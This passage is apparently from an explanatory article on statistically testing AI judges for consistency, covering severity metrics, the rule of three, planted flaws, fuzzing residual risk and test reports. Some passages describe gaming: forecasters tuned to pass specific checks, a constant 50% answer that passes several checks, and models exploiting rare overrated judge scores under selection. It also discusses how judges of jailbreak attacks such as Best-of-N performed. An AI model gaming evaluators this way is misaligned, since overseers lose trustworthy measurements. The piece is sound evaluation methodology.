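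The cyclic part can also show where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who can't agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles then occur only among similar items, so the broad ranking is still reliable. In their analysis of six films rated by Netflix users, the ratio was 0.30 at best, and the method showed that the relative positions of *Witness* and *October Sky* were untrustworthy.

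HodgeRank needs margins that measure how much better one item is than another. If a judge reports only wins and losses, coded as 1 and −1, a perfectly transitive ranking of five items gets a ratio of 0.2, because A should beat E by more than it beats B but the coding makes the margins equal. The ratio then contains the same information as the number of circular triads. Even with real margins, the ratio ignores their absolute size, so three nearly equal essays that beat each other in a circle by 0.1 points get a ratio of 1, the worst possible.

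### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas accounts for the stakes of the decision. If the judge's probability that one option is better changes from 0.55 to 0.45, the arbitrage score is 0.010 whether the judge is choosing between two jokes or deciding who gets bail. The formulas also don't show which of the two verdicts was wrong. Zhao and colleagues could separate harmful flips from helpful ones only because they had reference labels.

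Severity also depends on what triggered the violation. A verdict that flips because of a blank line is more worrying than one that flips after someone has rewritten half the text, because blank lines appear by accident and nobody would suspect them. Some test inputs are so odd that a failure on them means little. Paleka and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. For each check that combined several questions, they had a language model rate how relevant the questions were to each other in 2,000 combinations, and kept the 200 it rated highest.

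Finally, severity depends on how often the input occurs in use. Leela's failures on rotated boards came from randomly generated positions without pawns, which are rare in master-level chess. In a position from a real master-level game, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended, because that move let the opponent force a mating attack. An equally large gap on a random board would get the same score but would hardly ever lose anyone a game.

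When a tester can estimate how many times a violation's trigger will occur, how likely it is to change a decision for the worse, and how much harm such a change would do, multiplying the three gives a rough measure of expected harm. The estimates may be poor, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that these quantities are the same for every violation.

### Three violations compared

The following example is invented. Three judges each compare five items, A to E, and state the probability that one is better than another. At first, each judge's probabilities fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, with equal steps between neighbours. The steps are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which Jiang and colleagues list among the possible margins. A change that should make no difference then alters one comparison:

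- A judge that picks essays for a class discussion lowers the probability that A is better than E from 0.99 to 0.80 when A contains a quotation in an unusual font. This affects one comparison in 1,000.
- A judge that decides which of two applicants gets emergency housing lowers the probability that A has the stronger case than C from 0.55 to 0.45 when A's form contains an extra blank line. This affects one comparison in 50.
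- A judge that compares chatbot answers for a benchmark lowers the probability that A is better than E from 0.70 to 0.45 when E ends with a string of random characters that a search discovered. This affects one comparison in a million.

| Measure | Essays | Housing | Benchmark | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Benchmark |
| Does the decision flip? | No | Yes | Yes | Housing and benchmark |
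| Arbitrage metric | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.066 | Essays |
| Frequentist metric | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.37 | Essays |
| Circular triads | 0 | 1 | 3 | Benchmark |
| Fewest reversals | 0 | 1 | 1 | Housing and benchmark |
| Money pump (margins around the largest cycle of three) | 0 | 0.40 | 1.05 | Benchmark |
| Cyclicity ratio | 13% | 19% | 42% | Benchmark |
| Flipped decisions per 10,000 comparisons | 0 | 200 | 0.01 | Housing |

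The essay judge's violation scores as the most severe on both of Paleka and colleagues' metrics, even though the judge's decision never changes. The inconsistency would matter if another system used the probability itself, for example as a training reward, but not to a teacher who only wants to know which essay is better. A search that maximized the arbitrage metric would tend to find violations of this kind.

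The housing violation has the smallest gap and barely reaches the arbitrage threshold of 0.01, so a slightly higher tolerance would remove it from the results. Yet it flips 200 decisions in every 10,000, and each one determines who gets a home. The judge's near-even odds may mean the two applicants have similar needs, in which case choosing the wrong one does less harm. The tester would have to read some of the cases to find out.

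The benchmark violation ranks first under most of the formulas but would almost never occur by chance. Its frequency is the least certain figure in the table because it could rise sharply if the same judge were used to provide a training reward.

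## What a clean result certifies

What a tester can conclude from finding no violations depends on how they chose the inputs. Random probing puts an upper limit on how common violations are, but adversarial search does not. A clean adversarial search can still be good evidence against a particular kind of flaw if the tester knows how often the search finds such flaws when they exist.

### The rule of three

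Suppose a share p of all pairs violate the check. A random pair passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a tester finds no inconsistencies in n randomly sampled pairs, they can say with 95% confidence that the inconsistency rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. For 400 clean pairs, the limit is 0.75%.

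*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. It also warns that finding no side effects does not prove a drug has none, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The same question applies to tests of AI judges, because passing ten thousand paraphrases that each move one comma may not show much about a judge's consistency.

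The limit holds only for the check, tolerance and source of pairs used in the test. If a judge passes 400 paraphrase tests on school essays, the result doesn't limit its failure rate for swapped order or on legal briefs. The pairs must also be independent. If a judge passes all 2,400 comparisons on MT-Bench, 3/n gives a limit of 0.125%, but if the comparisons on each of its 80 questions tend to pass or fail together, the limit is closer to 3/80, or 3.75%. A tester who runs ten checks and wants 95% confidence in all ten limits together needs to use 5.3/n for each.

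The tester can use the rule without fixing the tolerance in advance. In a random sample of n pairs, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 3/n of all pairs have a larger gap than the largest one in the sample. The tester can therefore report the largest gap found, with 3/n as the limit on the share of pairs that exceed it. The limits would be misleading, however, if the tester dropped the failed checks and reported only the clean ones.

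### A clean chess sample and the violation it missed

Fluri and colleagues turned the board in 50,000 random chess positions, and Leela's evaluation never changed by more than 1.0. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.006% of random positions would produce a larger change. Yet one of their three evolutionary searches found a position that did.

Both results can be true. A rate of 0.006% allows for three such positions in every 50,000, and eight different pieces can be arranged on a chessboard in about 180 trillion ways. Even if nine in ten of these arrangements were illegal, 0.006% of the rest would be about a billion positions.

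The random sample also gave some reason to expect larger differences. Each time the threshold rose by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of positions above it fell by a factor of five to eight, ending at 0.01%. Another drop of that size would leave one position in 50,000 to 80,000 with a difference above 1.0. A random sample of 50,000 would miss all of them between 37% and 54% of the time.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a more rigorous way to make such extrapolations. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies it to software tests that compare a program's behaviour on similar inputs. The paper estimates the risk that a longer run would find a larger difference than any found so far. But extrapolating from ordinary differences can't reveal a flaw with a separate cause. For example, a judge whose scores rarely move by more than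 a point may still add five points for one odd phrase.

### Why a clean search gives no such limit

The other two evolutionary searches found no difference above 1.0. Each also analysed 50,000 positions, but 3/n does not apply to them. Its derivation multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if every pair is an independent draw from one population. In a search, most positions descend from earlier ones. If the early generations lead to a harmless region, thousands of later tests may be nearly identical. Evolved positions are also not a sample of any real population.

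The rule applies only to the random part of a search. Each chess search started from 1,000 random boards and may have restarted only twice, in which case it made 3,000 independent draws and the limit is 0.1%. Random probing of as many positions as the whole search examined gave a limit about 17 times lower.

The rule does work if the tester treats a whole run as one draw. If k independent runs all find no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of another run finding one is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

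| Clean runs | Upper limit on the chance that the next run finds a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One clean run is therefore very weak evidence that even the next run of the same search will be clean. Fifty-nine clean runs are good evidence that the search will usually end clean with that budget, but they put no limit on how many violations exist, because a search that can't find a certain kind of flaw will end clean every time.

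### Planting contradictions

A tester can measure what a search is able to find by planting known errors in copies of the judge and checking which ones the search finds. Shabadi and colleagues similarly planted errors in proofs to test judges. The simplest way to plant an error in a judge is to have a small program change the judge's score, before it reaches the search, whenever the text has a certain feature.

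Suppose a paraphrase check allows a hypothetical judge's scores for an essay and its paraphrase to differ by at most one point. The tester makes 30 copies of the judge, each altered to add two points to any essay with a particular feature, such as a semicolon in the first sentence. A paraphrase that adds or removes the feature therefore produces a violation. The flaw affects one random pair in 100 in ten of the copies, one in 10,000 in another ten, and one in a million in the last ten. Someone who doesn't know the features then runs the search once on each copy, with a budget of 5,000 pairs.

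| Random pairs affected | Flaws found by the search | Chance that 5,000 random pairs include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 of 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 of 10 | 0.5% |

Now the search ends clean on the real judge. Suppose the tester had thought it equally likely that the judge did or did not have a flaw of the middle kind. The search would miss such a flaw 20% of the time, so the probability that the judge has one falls to

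(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%.

A clean random sample of the same size would have lowered the probability of a flaw only to 38%. For the rarest kind of flaw, the clean search lowers the probability from 50% to 47%, so it is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. A single detection rate for all 30 copies (19 of 30) would hide this difference.

Ten copies of each kind is also a small sample. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 is 49% to 94%, so the 17% figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

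The larger weakness is that the planted flaws are limited to those the tester thought of. Real flaws may be harder to find, for example because they depend on a combination of features, or because no near misses guide the search towards them. The tester can reduce this problem by also checking whether the search rediscovers real flaws from earlier versions of the judge or from other judges. Leela provides a similar test, because an evaluation difference above 1.0 certainly exists. Two of the three searches failed to find one.

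Testers also can't use a flaw added by a program wrapped around the judge to test a search that uses the judge's internals, because the flaw is outside the judge. To test that kind of search, they have to train the flaw into a copy of the judge.

### Residual risk

Software engineers face the same problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop.

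One answer comes from ecology, where a researcher who sees only familiar species can expect to find few new ones. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through a program as a species and estimates the **discovery probability**, the chance that the next input takes a path that no earlier input took. A bug on a new path can't be more likely than a new path, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on the **residual risk**, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. In one testing campaign, the estimated discovery probability after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million.

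The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. A tester can apply it to an AI judge by treating each kind of violation as a species. Suppose 2,000 random pairs produce 60 violations of eleven kinds, and five of those kinds occur only once. The chance that the next pair shows a new kind is then about 5/2,000, or 0.25%. The rule of three can't estimate this chance, because the count of unseen kinds in the sample is zero by definition. For a random sample with no violations, the rule of three is simpler and doesn't require grouping violations into kinds.

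The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on whether discoveries made by the same input are counted separately or together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input is the first to reach a large section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that contain such elements, of which there are three, and gives an estimate of 0.03. On the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted to stop at a discovery probability of one in 1,000 should have stopped after about 6 minutes. The tester would have stopped after 356 minutes using the old estimate and after 7 using the new one.

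Even a good estimate of the discovery probability can be a loose upper limit on the risk of bugs, because most newly reached code contains no bugs. In four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme's estimates of the residual risk were still roughly 40 to 350 times too high.

### Estimates for an adaptive search

These estimates assume random inputs, but a greybox fuzzer adapts by keeping inputs that reach new code and building further inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk left after greybox fuzzing, because the chance of finding a bug rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may stop even though reaching the intended level of risk would take orders of magnitude longer.

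Estimators built for adaptive fuzzing are not yet accurate. In Lee and Böhme's tests on adaptive campaigns, one existing estimator was typically too low by a factor of more than 2,000, another was too high by a factor of about 70, and their own was too high by a factor of about 33. Overestimates are the safer error because they lead to more testing.

Testers can also plot a discovery curve, the number of distinct finds against the number of calls. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. For a judge with no violations so far, the tester could plot the largest gap instead. A flat curve is a sensible reason to stop spending money on a search, but it may mean only that the search is stuck. Lee and Böhme's imaginary program would have produced a nearly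 flat curve just before the hundredth input.

### Other searchers and redesigned searches

A second search adds most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If two searches each miss a certain flaw 40% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 16% of the time. If both searches use the same language model to write the test inputs, they may miss the same flaws, and the chance that both miss this one could be close to 40%. Changing that model can matter a lot, as Lai and colleagues found when they replaced BiasScope's teacher model.

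The tester can measure how much the two searches' findings overlap by running both on the same copies with planted flaws. Repeating one search on each copy helps show whether more runs would find more flaws. A detection rate of one in ten may mean that each run has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, in which case 20 runs would find most of them. It may also mean that the search always finds one easy flaw and never finds the other nine, in which case more runs won't help.

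Standard searches can fail against a judge simply because its design obstructs them. This has long happened in research on image classifiers, where many defences against deliberately altered images looked strong because standard attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke many such defences by studying how each one worked and designing an attack for it. Some defences had hidden the signal that the standard attacks followed without removing the weakness. Fluri and colleagues draw a similar lesson from this history, that adding complexity to stop attacks often leaves the bugs in place and makes them harder to find.

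An AI judge's design can make its weaknesses harder to find, even if no one intended that. If a developer rounds scores to whole numbers, a search guided by small score changes may find nothing unless the tester adapts it to use the probabilities of the scores or to average over repeated calls. If the judge rewrites every input in a standard form before scoring it, small changes in wording may never reach the scoring step. The tester could instead search for wordings that make the rewriting step lose or change something important. A clean result is therefore more convincing when the tester knew how the judge worked and had time to adapt the search.

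### When consistency can be proved

If a judge has few possible inputs, the tester can try them all. Fluri and colleagues' bail test comes close to this case. The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, saw only a description of the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, the suspect's sex and age, and three tallies of earlier offences. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers made five variants with a lighter record and five with a heavier one. The judge contradicted itself on 78 suspects (5%) at temperature zero and on 21 at a temperature of 0.5. Only ten of the 78 contradictions were between a clear yes and a clear no, and the rest involved an "undecided" verdict. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because a model can easily apply a simple rule to so few features.

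The test covered only a sample of the variants, so a clean result would not have proved the judge consistent. But for any one charge description, a complete test would be feasible. With two sexes, 60 ages, up to 20 earlier convictions, up to five juvenile offences of each type, and a felony or a misdemeanour, there are 181,440 possible records. The tester needs one verdict on each and only has to compare records that differ by a single step, because if the judge refuses bail on one record and grants it on a much worse one, its verdict must become more favourable at some single step between them.

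Noise complicates such a proof, because the judge may give a different verdict the next time it is run on the same record. The developer can store the 181,440 verdicts and reuse them from then on. The stored table is provably consistent with this check, although its verdicts may still be wrong.

Testing every possible input isn't feasible for free text. If 20 words in an essay can each be kept or replaced with one of three synonyms, there are 4²⁰ versions, or about a trillion. Testing them all at 1,000 verdicts a second would take about 35 years, and that covers only one essay and one narrow kind of paraphrase.

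Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a set can break a rule, without testing the inputs one by one. But as Fluri and colleagues note, even verifying that small changes to an input never alter a network's output is NP-hard. In the worst case, the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the output, but the range can become too wide to prove anything. Paraphrases add another difficulty because nobody has mathematically defined the set of all texts with the same meaning.

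A developer can instead guarantee by design that a judge passes some checks. If the system scores each answer once, stores the score and prefers the higher-scoring answer, its preferences can't depend on the order of the answers or form a cycle. This removes those contradictions but may leave the errors that caused them.

### Judges built to pass the checks

Paleka and colleagues used a method, ArbitrageForecaster, to try to make a forecaster more consistent. Given a question, it generates related questions, asks the underlying model about all of them, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. For the negation check, it asks for the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't, then returns the corrected probability that it happens.

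The method does not guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the method answers the original question with about 0.55, from the first two forecasts, and the first paraphrase with about 0.65, from the last two, so the two answers still differ. Applying the method to its own answers reduces the gap. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles after four rounds. The "expected evidence" check requires the probability of P to equal the average of its probabilities if Q is true and if Q is false, weighted by how likely each case is.

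| Checks used for the correction | Violations of those checks | Violations of the limits on "P and Q" | Average arbitrage score, ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 12% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 39% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

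Every version of the forecaster improved on the checks used to correct it. Correcting for negation made the forecaster less consistent overall and less accurate, while correcting for expected evidence improved both. A clean result on a check the developer has targeted is therefore weak evidence about performance on the others. One round of correcting for all ten checks would take 49 calls and cost about two cents per question, while four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

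Prompting had similarly narrow effects. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its share of large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five extra violations, so both may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to these other checks. Telling the model to answer a standard rewording of each question did not clearly improve even paraphrase consistency.

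Optimising for consistency can also reward useless answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, much like the constant judge described earlier. They suggest training against an adversary that writes new checks the forecaster is likely to fail. A tester should likewise keep some checks and recipes secret from the developer, and also test whether the judge responds to real changes.

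### Clean on ordinary inputs, unreliable on selected ones

The rule of three assumes that the judge will face the same kind of inputs in use as in the test. This assumption fails when someone selects inputs based on the verdicts they receive. Suppose a judge greatly overrates 0.006% of a model's answers, a rate that 50,000 clean random tests could not rule out. If the model writes 10,000 answers to a question and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 45% chance that at least one answer is overrated, and selecting the highest score will favour that answer.

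Safety researchers use AI judges to decide whether an attack on a chatbot has produced a harmful reply. Earlier validation had shown high agreement between such judges and people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of these judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of 2,746 replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges were right only about 55% of the time on average. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but it came last after a correction for harmless replies that the judge had flagged as harmful.

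The human labels cover only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably do better on the full output of the attacks. Optimisation by the attacker may not be the main cause of their poor performance. On Llama-3.1-8B, replies to unaltered requests were among the hardest to judge, and replies did not become consistently harder or easier to judge as the attacks progressed. Selecting replies with a single judge may have been enough to make the other judges do little better than chance.

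Asking several judges would not have solved the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%.

The study measured accuracy, not consistency, but a violation rate measured on ordinary pairs could be just as misleading. If a judge will choose among many candidates or supply a training reward, the tester should draw the random sample from outputs that have already been through that selection or training. The tester should also repeat the test as training changes the model's outputs.

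### What a test report may claim

A report on a clean result should state the check, the tolerance, the source of the inputs and the version of the judge, and keep the random test separate from the search. It should not call the judge "consistent" without these qualifications. For the invented essay judge, it could read:

> The testers checked whether paraphrasing an essay changes its average score over ten calls by more than one point, using version 3 of the judge with its current instructions. They drew 6,000 essays independently from those submitted in October, paraphrased each one once, and found no violations. With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 2,000 such essays would produce a violation when paraphrased in the same way. They also ran an evolutionary search 20 times independently, with 5,000 pairs per run, and found no confirmed violation. With 95% confidence, another run would have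 less than a 14% chance of finding one. On copies of the judge with planted flaws, a single run found 10 of 10 flaws that affect one pair in 100, 8 of 10 that affect one in 10,000, and 1 of 10 that affect one in a million. The developer did not train the judge on this check or see the test essays. The results do not apply to other checks, other kinds of writing, later versions of the judge, or essays by a model trained on the judge's scores, and they do not show that the scores are correct.
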